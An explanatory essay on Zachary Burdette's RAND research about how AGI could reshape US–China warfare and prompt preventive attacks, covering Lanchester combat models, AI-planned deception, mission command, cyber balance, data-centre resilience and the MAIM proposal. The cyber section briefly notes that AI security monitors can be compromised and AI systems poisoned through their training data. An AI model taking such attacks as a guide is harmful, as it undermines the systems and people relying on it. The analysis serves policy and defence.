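# Zachary Burdette on AGI, the military balance and US–China strategic stability

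## Who Zachary Burdette is and what the work asks

Zachary Burdette is a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Burdette studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the way states fight, and whether a race between the United States and China to build it could lead to war. The goal of that race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Burdette and Demelash (2025) define in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks.

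The military balance is the relative ability of two states to win a war against each other, and it depends partly on how they would fight. Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival has a strong incentive to start a war or to strike first in a crisis, so it affects whether they would fight at all. One can change without the other. A new weapon might help both sides equally, leaving the balance unchanged, but make any crisis more dangerous because whoever fires first gains the most. One state could also pull far ahead of another without either wanting a war.

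### From alliance strategy to AI

Burdette came to AI from the study of conventional military strategy. According to an early author page on Lawfare, a national security site, Burdette was a master's student in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program, concentrating in military operations, and had interned at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Burdette is also an alum of the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 2026, Burdette and six RAND colleagues published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The MIT programme listed Burdette at the time as an associate political scientist at RAND.

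Burdette's earlier research is about what happens when a great power changes how much it does abroad. *The Limits of Restraint* (2022), which Burdette wrote with Miranda Priebe, Kristen Gunness and Karl Mueller, examined the military implications of a less ambitious US strategy in the Asia-Pacific. Burdette then worked with Priebe and Scott Behmer on a 2025 study of how NATO allies might respond if the United States pulled back its forces and commitments from Europe. RAND published both. Neither concerns AI, but the NATO study examines how governments would react to a change in the power available to defend them, and a race for AGI raises a similar problem. In that race, the change comes from a technology, and the governments that have to react include a hostile one.

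### RAND's programme on AGI

RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd say the initiative's central question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They do not claim to know when or even whether AGI will come. They treat it as a technically credible possibility because a government that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it did come. In September 2025 the initiative was part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which that month published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of outside papers, jointly with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. By March 2026 RAND had a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, and it lists Predd as the director. The centre does research and runs "Day After" games,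 simulations in which officials, executives and academics work through a sudden disruption from advanced AI. RAND says there have been hundreds of these games.

Philanthropists pay for a good part of this work. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page lists its funding sources as gifts and RAND's own operating income, and states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the same centre, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) name their project's donors: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave RAND $6 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* grant page, and RAND's president, Jason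 Matheny, allocated the money to the Technology and Security Policy Center. The gift was part of Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI. Burdette's published conclusions give little sign that such money tilts his research toward alarm, which would be a reasonable concern given its purpose. He and Demelash judge the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

Much of the programme's work fits a list of five national security problems that Mitre and Predd set out in 2025. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that March, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that its owner could cripple the other side's defences in its first attack. It might shift the balance of power more broadly,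 as militaries adopt it at scale. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides amateurs through making dangerous weapons. It might become autonomous enough to count as a global actor in its own right. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might be destabilising whatever the technology turns out to do, because a contest for superiority can trigger the conflict it was meant to deter. Burdette's research deals mostly with the shift in power and the dangers of the race. In the testimony, Mitre also mentioned three of the four military competitions that Burdette and colleagues analysed in 2026: hiding against finding, precision against mass, and centralised against decentralised command.

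The programme's other proposals should not be attributed to Burdette. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, two of his co-authors on the 2026 warfare report, wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) without him. They argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They present this as an alternative both to winning the race and to slowing it down.

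### The three works

Burdette and Hiwot Demelash posted their paper on preventive attack as a preprint on 2 May 2025, and RAND published a revised version later that year. They ask whether the development of AGI could tempt a state to use force, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival.

A preventive attack means using force now to stop a future shift in power, when no enemy attack is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack, but Israel's government feared what Iraq might do once it had one. The AGI equivalent would be a strike on a rival's data centres before its system was finished. A preemptive attack means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Egyptian troops had massed in the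 Sinai and Israeli leaders expected war within days, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked.

The difference matters for policy because the two fears have different remedies. A state about to preempt may hold back if its rival pulls troops away from the border or explains an alarming exercise. Such reassurance does much less for a state considering prevention, because it fears what its rival will be able to do in several years. A rival that is peaceful today cannot easily prove that it will stay peaceful once it is much stronger.

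Such a state would worry about an AGI monopoly, a period in which only one state has AGI, and about a first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit a state gains by developing or adopting a technology before its rivals. Whether the benefit lasts matters because a state that could catch up by building its own AGI six months later would dislike coming second but have little reason to go to war over it. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

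The title and summary changed a little between versions. The preprint's summary described scenarios in which pressure to act leads to preventive *wars*, while the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive *military action*. The newer wording is safer because a state can strike a facility without starting a general war, as Israel did when it attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor.

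In July 2025 Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak published "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other global dangers. The article widens the question from preventive attack to other ways AI might lead to a major war.

Any argument about war between the United States and China has to account for both countries' nuclear weapons, and in particular for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If one state destroyed all of its rival's missile silos and bomber bases, a few surviving submarines armed with nuclear missiles could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. Even a first strike that successful would leave the attacker worse off than not striking, and its leaders are deterred because they know this beforehand.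 Deterrence therefore depends on the submarines surviving, and it could weaken if AI made it possible to locate all of them or cut their communications.

The warfare report of January 2026 is the longest of the three works and the least concerned with how a war might begin. Burdette wrote it with Chad Heitzenrater, David Frelinger, Dwight Phillips, Edward Geist, Jacob Heim and Karl Mueller. They ask how AI could change warfighting and divide the question into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command and control, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They conclude that the US military may have to give up some of its traditional ways of operating to get the most out of AI.

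### How the arguments proceed

All three works draw on theory, history and simple models, and none forecasts when AGI will arrive. Burdette and Demelash describe their perspective as political rather than technical. They suppose that rapid progress toward AGI continues, and ask how it would affect relations between states. Burdette and colleagues make a similar supposition in the warfare report, which ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* summarizes as the question of what happens when human brainpower stops being a bottleneck in war. They use a mathematical model of combat that dates from the First World War to compare a few excellent weapons with many cheaper ones. They call the result a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, and that description seems right.

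The advantage of arguing this way is that people who disagree about AI timelines by twenty years can still use the same analysis. Its conclusions depend on how AGI changes the distribution of power and how quickly, and much less on when AGI arrives. But there is almost nothing to check those conclusions against, because no two states have ever been through a race for AGI. The early nuclear age is the obvious precedent, but it is a single case, and it is much easier to say whether a state has a bomb than whether it has reached a given level of machine intelligence. Burdette and Demelash base their judgement that the probability of war is low on argument, not on observed frequencies.

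The argument also depends on what leaders believe about AGI, which may be quite different from what AGI can do and can shift well before any AGI exists. No government would bomb a data centre to stop a technology it considered trivial. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the RAND version of the paper in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He points out that if the risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive military advantages, then the people who brief officials on how powerful AI may become could be making an attack more likely. He does not recommend keeping officials uninformed.

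### Why the question is current

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has made bringing AI into the country's armed forces a top priority. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles, published between January 2024 and July 2025, from 16 journals and newspapers linked to China's People's Liberation Army. Much of the writing is about using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Little of it is about the risk of escalation or of AI escaping human control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such articles may be a poor guide to what the army does or what its commanders discuss in private, but they suggest that the United States and China hold talks on these neglected subjects.

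In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, treats this as a valuable first step with much still to do.

Human control of nuclear weapons helps most against preemptive attack, where a warning system mistakes an accident for the start of an attack and a person may still catch the error. It protects less against preventive attack, because a government that fears its rival's coming AGI may have understood the situation correctly.

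## How AI could change a war between equals

In their January 2026 report on warfare, Burdette and six RAND colleagues assume that AI has removed human intelligence as a constraint on fighting, so each army has as much skilled planning, analysis and piloting as it can use. They also assume that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI. The limits on two equally skilled armies are then mostly mundane, such as the price of an aircraft, a jammed radio link or the difficulty of telling a missile launcher from a decoy.

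Assuming parity also narrows the results. It excludes attacks meant to secure or prevent an AGI monopoly, and a state that had AGI while its enemy did not might gain a larger military advantage than any considered here.

### Quantity and quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, which costs around $80 million. Burdette and colleagues think AI will favour larger numbers of cheaper ones, for two reasons. First, cheap one-way attack drones can now hit as accurately as a costly cruise missile once did. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for them. Second, removing the pilot makes aircraft cheaper. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, a robotic fighter roughly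 similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20.

Whether the cheaper force wins depends on how numbers trade against quality. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of this during the First World War. Suppose that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemies multiplied by how quickly each of them kills. If A is the number of expensive jets, B the number of cheap drones, and q how many times more lethal a jet is than a drone, then:

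dA/dt = −B and dB/dt = −qA

So qA² − B² stays constant throughout the battle, and the jets win if qA² is larger than B². This is the Lanchester square law, in which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its number. The number is squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

The report's example has 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, against 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win, with about 304 left after destroying every jet. Each jet costs as much as 4.7 drones, so the 950 drones cost as much as 202 jets, about two-thirds as much as the force they destroy. If both sides spent the same amount, the jets would have to be more than 22 times as lethal to win, since 4.7² is about 22.

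The ninefold edge comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1 over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage. Burdette and colleagues suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. That seems reasonable as long as both sides have similar AI, but the figure comes from one historical case. Allied pilots also exploited their numbers by attacking the jets as they took off and landed, which the equations leave out.

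I would put more weight on a different problem, which is that the result depends on the square law.

According to ScienceBlog, the jets can kill nine enemies for every loss. If that ratio held for the whole battle, 300 jets would destroy 2,700 drones before running out, so they would beat 950. Strength would then be quality times number, which is Lanchester's linear law. Under the square law, the jets get nine kills per loss only when the numbers are equal, and against 950 drones they start with fewer than three kills per loss.

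| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 300 jets | 810,000 | 2,700 |
| Strength of 950 drones | 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | Drones | Jets |
| Drones needed to match the jets | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of those drones, relative to the jets | 64% | 191% |

The square law fits aimed fire when a whole force can concentrate on the remaining targets. The linear law fits a series of one-on-one duels, where extra aircraft have to wait, and unaimed fire into an area, where a denser force gives the enemy more to hit. Long-range missiles and shared sensor data bring air combat closer to the square law, while jamming and scarce runways bring it closer to the linear law. If the 950 drones arrive in two equal waves, the jets destroy both and still have about 200 aircraft left, even under the square law. Arriving in waves would be a serious problem for the United States in a war over Taiwan,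 because its aircraft would have to come from a few distant bases while China's flew from the nearby mainland.

The cost ratio also calls for caution, because it compares the price of two aircraft and leaves out the missiles, tankers and bases that a large drone force would need. The Me 262's edge over the Mustang also doesn't show how much better a J-20 is than a Valkyrie. The arithmetic gives good reason to think that many cheap aircraft can beat fewer, better ones at a lower price, but the figure of 950 drones should be read as an illustration rather than a forecast.

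### Hiding and finding

Greater numbers help a force only if it can find its targets. Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI can also help the side that is hiding. Many people expect instead that AI will make targets easy to find. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) includes a prediction by Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, that hiding may become impossible in a world "becoming one giant sensor".

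They call the systems that would do this "fog of war machines". The term is older than the report. Edward Geist, one of the seven co-authors, had already written about AI and misdirection with Marjory Blumenthal, then also at RAND. In *Military Deception* (2019), they argued that technologies of misdirection were beating efforts to see everything on the battlefield. In the full article, in War on the Rocks, they described fog of war machines as automated planners of deception.

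Suppose a commander has ten missile launchers to protect. An AI planner might send out forty decoys, some physical dummies and some only radio transmitters. It could schedule the real launchers' movements for gaps in satellite coverage and generate radio traffic for units that do not exist. Occasionally it might reveal a real launcher on purpose, so the enemy could no longer assume that anything easy to see was fake. Armies have done all of this before, but haphazardly. The phantom armies of D-Day, and Operation Mincemeat, in which British intelligence planted false papers on a corpse, owed a lot to talented amateurs. AI could make deception a routine optimisation problem of creating as much confusion as possible with the decoys available.

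The enemy can respond by combining data from many sensors, but this is difficult. If a radar, a satellite and a listening post each detect ten objects, an analyst has to work out which detections belong to the same object. With two of these sensors, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the detections, and a standard algorithm finds the best match quickly. Adding the third raises the number to about 13 trillion, and each convincing decoy raises it further. With three sensors, the general problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

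NP-hardness is not a very strong argument by itself, because it describes the worst cases and approximate methods often work well enough. Air traffic controllers rely on merged radar data every day, although airliners do not try to deceive them as an enemy would. The better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. A system that detects fakes, for example, needs genuine examples to learn from. Geist and Blumenthal point out in their War on the Rocks article that an army can keep such examples scarce, or add the telltale flaws of a fake to its real signals.

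Large numbers of cheap drones could defeat some of this deception. An enemy with several hundred spare drones may not need to know which ten of fifty apparent launchers are real, because it can attack all fifty. Decoys then work only if each costs much less than the weapon used to destroy it, and a decoy that has to fool radar, heat sensors and cameras at once will not always be cheap. Deception can also undo the advantage of numbers, because drones that fire at decoys are not concentrating their fire as the square law requires. In a real war, quantity and hiding would affect each other, though Burdette and colleagues treat them as separate building blocks. Runways and ports cannot move, and missile submarines raise a separate question because nuclear deterrence depends on them.

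Both sides are already working on deception. Opinio Juris describes rapid development of generative AI to spoof text and audio messages and create "ghost" signals. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's People's Liberation Army is training troops in "counter-AI warfare". Soldiers learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's systems. They also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong. An American force that adopted deception would therefore be catching up with China, at least in this respect.

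### Centralised and decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues think militaries will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to centralize command, with one highly capable system at headquarters directing every unit, or to decentralize it further, with autonomous swarms making their own decisions, though either is plausible.

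Their reason is that commanders are limited more by a lack of information than by a lack of brainpower. For example, a unit at a bridge can see that the approach road has turned to mud, while headquarters knows that another brigade needs the bridge by nightfall. More brainpower at either end does not supply the missing fact. Someone has to transmit it, and in a war between capable opponents the enemy will jam transmissions or use them to locate the sender.

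*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College's press, illustrates the idea with a scene in which an officer called Shevchenko uses DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. AI flags intermittent heat signatures in a ravine as a possible artillery staging point. Shevchenko gets only the information needed at that moment and requests a strike without waiting for full reports, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the wider battle.

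The scene also shows how the argument could fail. Shevchenko depends on a shared data system, and if that system can deliver tailored intelligence to a junior officer, headquarters may be able to use it to order the strike directly. Generals have delegated partly because they could not follow many small fights at once. If AI removes that limit, as the report's premise implies, one reason for delegation disappears wherever communications are good. Political leaders may also want tight control over targets in a war against a nuclear-armed state, however capable the local units are. The case for mission command is strongest when the enemy can cut the links, and it seems sensible to plan for that in a war between the United States and China.

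### Cyber offence and defence

Cyberattackers have an advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could begin to reverse this advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws.

The reduction in flaws would have to be large. As an invented example, suppose a network has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one, so is almost certain to find at least one. Removing 90% of the flaws still leaves the attacker with a 63% chance, and removing 99% cuts it to about 10%. But AI also helps attackers search, and if it raises the chance of finding each flaw from 1% to 10%, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the ten remaining flaws goes back up to 65%. Defenders therefore benefit only if AI removes flaws faster than it improves the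 search for them.

Attackers may also gain first, even if defenders gain more in the long run. Burdette and colleagues are optimistic about defending software that AI has helped make safer before it is deployed. But armed forces will run older code for many years, often in weapons that stay in service for decades, and attackers can use a new model against that code as soon as the model is available. Defenders can run the same model on their own systems first, with access to the source code, and patch the flaws they find, but they have to test and install each patch without disabling the weapon. If two states went to war in 2028, they would fight with the software they had by then, so a long-run advantage for defence might come too late to help either.

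Even the long-run conclusion has an important exception, because AI systems become targets. If a military gave an AI security monitor access to its whole network to watch for intruders, an enemy who compromised the monitor would get the same access. An enemy could also compromise an AI system by poisoning its data, and the Chinese training that Singer and Graham describe already includes this tactic.

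*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review drawing on the literature and discussions with prominent scholars, assesses the balance between offense and defense separately from the character of cyber conflict. AI could leave that balance roughly unchanged and still make attacks much faster, giving commanders less time to work out what has happened.

### What the US military would have to change

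Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mass means buying robotic aircraft cheap enough to lose, and resisting the urge to add expensive features. Deception has often been an afterthought and would need serious investment. American officers already know mission command, so the main task is to avoid using AI to take decisions away from them. Cyber resilience means being able to keep fighting after an enemy gets into the network, which is useful whether or not the report is right about the long run.

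The advice on mass is probably the hardest to follow. Exploiting AI is as much an organisational challenge as a technological one, according to ScienceBlog's account of the paper. Cheap drones, for example, lose their value if every office involved adds a requirement. Better radar and longer range could bring the cost ratio down from 4.7 to 1 to below 3 to 1, at which point a drone force large enough to cancel a ninefold quality edge would cost more than the jets. Some extra range may be unavoidable in the Pacific.

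The Pentagon has tried to remove some of the obstacles to adopting AI. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. It also required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry called this work necessary but insufficient. They argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced system first, and that without better policy, staff and infrastructure, adoption will stay in a handful of enthusiastic offices. The 30-day deadline is also in some tension with the warning that AI systems become targets, because waiving tests to meet it could leave weaknesses that an enemy later exploits.

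Ruzic (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, arguing that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity pushes adversaries toward more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. Ruzic's evidence includes strike data on Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it). The criticism fits Burdette and colleagues' concern about over-designed weapons, but lessons from the Lancet may transfer poorly to a war across the Pacific, where weapons have to fly much farther.

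Burdette and colleagues conclude that the advantage might go to whichever side manages the transition best, but they do not predict whether the United States or China would gain more. Their four verdicts do not obviously favour either country. China's manufacturing capacity should help it build mass, and its forces are already practising deception against AI. The United States has more experience of delegating decisions to junior officers, which China would find difficult to copy because its command system is more centralised.

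## When a race to AGI could lead to a preventive attack

The warfare report assumes that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI. Burdette and Demelash drop that assumption in their 2025 paper on preventive attack.

War is expensive, so two states in a dispute should usually prefer some deal to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, a 1995 article that Burdette and Demelash cite, the political scientist James Fearon explained how a coming shift in power can prevent a deal. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, nothing forces it to keep the promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

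Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by going to war. Each has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 50 − 20, or 30, to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. Now suppose one of them will soon have AGI, which will raise its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 10 − 20, or −10, to the weaker state, which would rather give up everything than fight. If it expects to end up with nothing, it does better by fighting today, while fighting is still worth 30. The rising state also wants to avoid that war and would willingly promise to keep splitting the 100 evenly. But the weaker state can't rely on this promise, because both sides know that the rising state could soon take everything.

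The rising state could try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest (2026) use game theory in *Demonstrating Restraint* to show why this is hard. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked while it is rising, because it plans to exploit its strength later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful state would make, so the sacrifice doesn't show which kind of state it is. A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Embarrassment over a broken public pledge is unlikely to be that large when the gain is dominance over a rival. A state's intentions can also change with its next government.

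Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. A rival may doubt that AGI will bring dominance, or expect to catch up eventually, in which case modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash argue that the temptation to attack depends on how power is expected to shift, how effective the preventive options are, how costly they are, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Clark quotes these four variables from the RAND version.

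The shift matters most if it is large, fast and lasting. A small shift isn't worth a war, and a slow one gives the declining state time to build its own AGI, find allies or strike a series of smaller bargains. A laboratory's breakthrough doesn't change the military balance until armed forces and industries use it, so slow adoption weakens the pressure to attack even if the technology is very powerful. Clark adds that AI able to improve itself could spread much faster and make an attack more likely.

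Extremely fast progress might instead make an attack less likely, since a state cannot prevent something it learns about afterwards. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers how China might respond to an American bid for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. If the transition took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, while a sudden jump might catch it unawares. The most dangerous pace may therefore be intermediate, too fast for a rival to catch up but slow enough for it to organise an attack.

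The second variable is effectiveness, or how much an attack would achieve. Suppose a rival's progress depends mostly on computing capacity, which doubles every year. Destroying three-quarters of that capacity would set the rival back two years, and destroying 90% would set it back a little over three. The rival would keep its engineers and algorithms, and would have a strong reason to rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Whether the delay is enough depends on what the attacker can do in two or three years.

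A preventive attack could provoke retaliation, which between the United States and China could be nuclear. The least risky options also tend to be the least effective. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run might provoke little response, but it might also delay the rival by only a few weeks. Missile strikes could do much more damage, but they could also start a general war.

The last variable is whether conflict seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count coercion as well as armed conflict, so a state may be afraid even if it does not expect an invasion. For example, it might expect its rival to make excessive demands over Taiwan once the rival is stronger. A state that expects war anyway may prefer to fight while its odds are better, but it has little reason to fight if it thinks its rival would leave it alone.

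A simple formula shows how the four fit together. An attack is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability that the rival will exploit its strength, s is the probability that the attack stops the shift, L is the loss if the rival does exploit its strength, and C is the cost of attacking. Patell and Guest derive a version of this in which the attack always works, so s is 1. The state then attacks only if p is greater than C divided by L. In the example above, waiting could cost the weaker state 50 and war costs 20, so it attacks if it is more than 40% sure that its rival will turn on it.

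If the attack has an even chance of working, the state has to be more than 80% sure. Halving the loss, as slow adoption might, or doubling the cost of the attack has the same effect. Any two of these changes together push the threshold above 100%, so even certainty would not justify an attack. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a further reason to hold back, which is that a failed strike could turn a peaceful rival into a hostile one.

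### Why war is unlikely, and what could change that

The formula helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war over AGI is unlikely, since weakness in any one variable can be enough to prevent an attack. According to the RAND version, leaders might "roll the iron dice" only if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could stop this without escalating to a general war that could destroy them anyway.

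Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, citing Burdette and Demelash. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop "ostensibly harmless activity". A data centre training an AI system looks much like one serving videos, and a government would struggle to persuade its allies or its own public that such a building justified a war.

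But they also think that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself at an accelerating rate. Such evidence would affect several variables together. Leaders convinced that AGI was about to transform the balance of power might also become more suspicious of their rival and more willing to attack with a lower chance of success. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the beliefs needed for an attack as independent and multiply their small probabilities. The risk could stay very low for years and then rise sharply.

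A RAND exercise gives some support to Clark's worry that briefing leaders on AGI's power could make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of games in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response need not be a military one, and people who already favoured strong action may have been readier to believe in the advantage. Even so, the exercise suggests that beliefs about the technology influence what officials are willing to do.

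Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. This may reduce the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. It seems better to tell leaders that AGI could be decisive, but also that this is uncertain, that armies adopt new technology slowly, and that a strike might achieve little.

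### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This seems counterintuitive at first, because a state that loses the race to AGI may be at its rival's mercy, while a state that loses a monopoly only has to share its advantage.

One way to reach this result is to compare the two states on each variable. A state that is behind doesn't know whether its rival's next system will be AGI, when AGI will arrive or how much difference it will make. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it has a much better idea of what its rival is about to gain. It may also be able to use AGI to find the rival's facilities, sabotage them and defend itself against the response, which would make an attack more effective and reduce the damage it suffers in return. The state that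 is behind can't use AGI in these ways, and if its attack fails, it will have provoked a rival that may soon be far stronger.

However, a state with a monopoly on AGI would have attractive alternatives to force. It could use its lead to improve its own AI, or offer its rival a share of the benefits in return for limits on development. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. None of this refutes the finding, which is only that one unlikely event is more likely than another.

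*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the abstract of another RAND paper, posted in Spanish, draws the same distinction. It considers how leaders would respond if a competitor seemed close to winning, and how they would respond if they had AGI themselves and faced challenges to their new dominance.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of a preventive attack continues after one country wins the race to AGI, and the winner may be the one to attack. Their finding suggests that the United States should worry at least as much about being tempted to attack after getting AGI first, when its officials might expect their superiority to be brief, as about what China might do to stop it. American debate tends to focus on what China might do.

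### Making data centres harder to destroy

Burdette and Demelash advise making AI infrastructure, including power plants and supply chains, more resilient, so that an attack would take more resources and achieve less. If AGI comes from training ever larger models on ever more computers, which they call hyperscaling, they recommend investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

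Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more places, hardening makes each place harder to destroy, and redundancy lets the remaining sites take over the work of those that are lost. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one site and has to destroy all of them to stop the programme, its chance of complete success is 73% with three sites and about 12% with twenty. A real programme would suffer long before it lost its last site, but the attacker would be much less confident that a single operation could stop it.

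The commitment problem makes promises unreliable, but the advice has the advantage that a state can protect its own data centres without trusting its rival.

Resilience has limits, though. Splitting a training run between distant sites can slow it down, because the computers have to exchange large amounts of data, and each additional site gives spies another place to get into. Chip factories are harder to disperse than data centres, and a large share of the world's advanced chips still comes from Taiwan. Resilience is also most stabilising when both sides have it. If only one did, its rival would remain exposed, and the better-protected state might feel freer to attack.

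The advice also depends on how a state reaches AGI. If a better algorithm made AGI possible on a modest number of computers, the infrastructure would be easy to hide, so attacks would be less effective and there would be less need to harden it. However, fear of a hidden programme might increase.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival proposal would keep the peace by relying on each side's ability to disrupt the other's AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, put it forward in March 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would know this beforehand, so none would make the attempt.

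MAIM has some attractions. It is proposed as an alternative to unrestrained development, to a voluntary halt that every great power would have to respect, and to a government-led project that seeks a monopoly. It doesn't require the two sides to trust each other. If a bid for dominance were visible for months, the other side would have time to respond. And if Rendall and colleagues are right that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, then a threat of sabotage is more believable than it would be in an ordinary dispute.

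Soon after the proposal appeared, three of Burdette's RAND colleagues objected to it in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr (2026) restated the main criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

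The lack of a threshold seems the most serious of these problems. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little with each new model, so a government could always decide to wait for more evidence. By the time the evidence was clear, it might be too late to act. The argument about hundreds of targets is weaker if, as Burdette and Demelash fear, development depends on a few critical sites. It becomes stronger if governments follow their advice and disperse those sites. That advice conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable.

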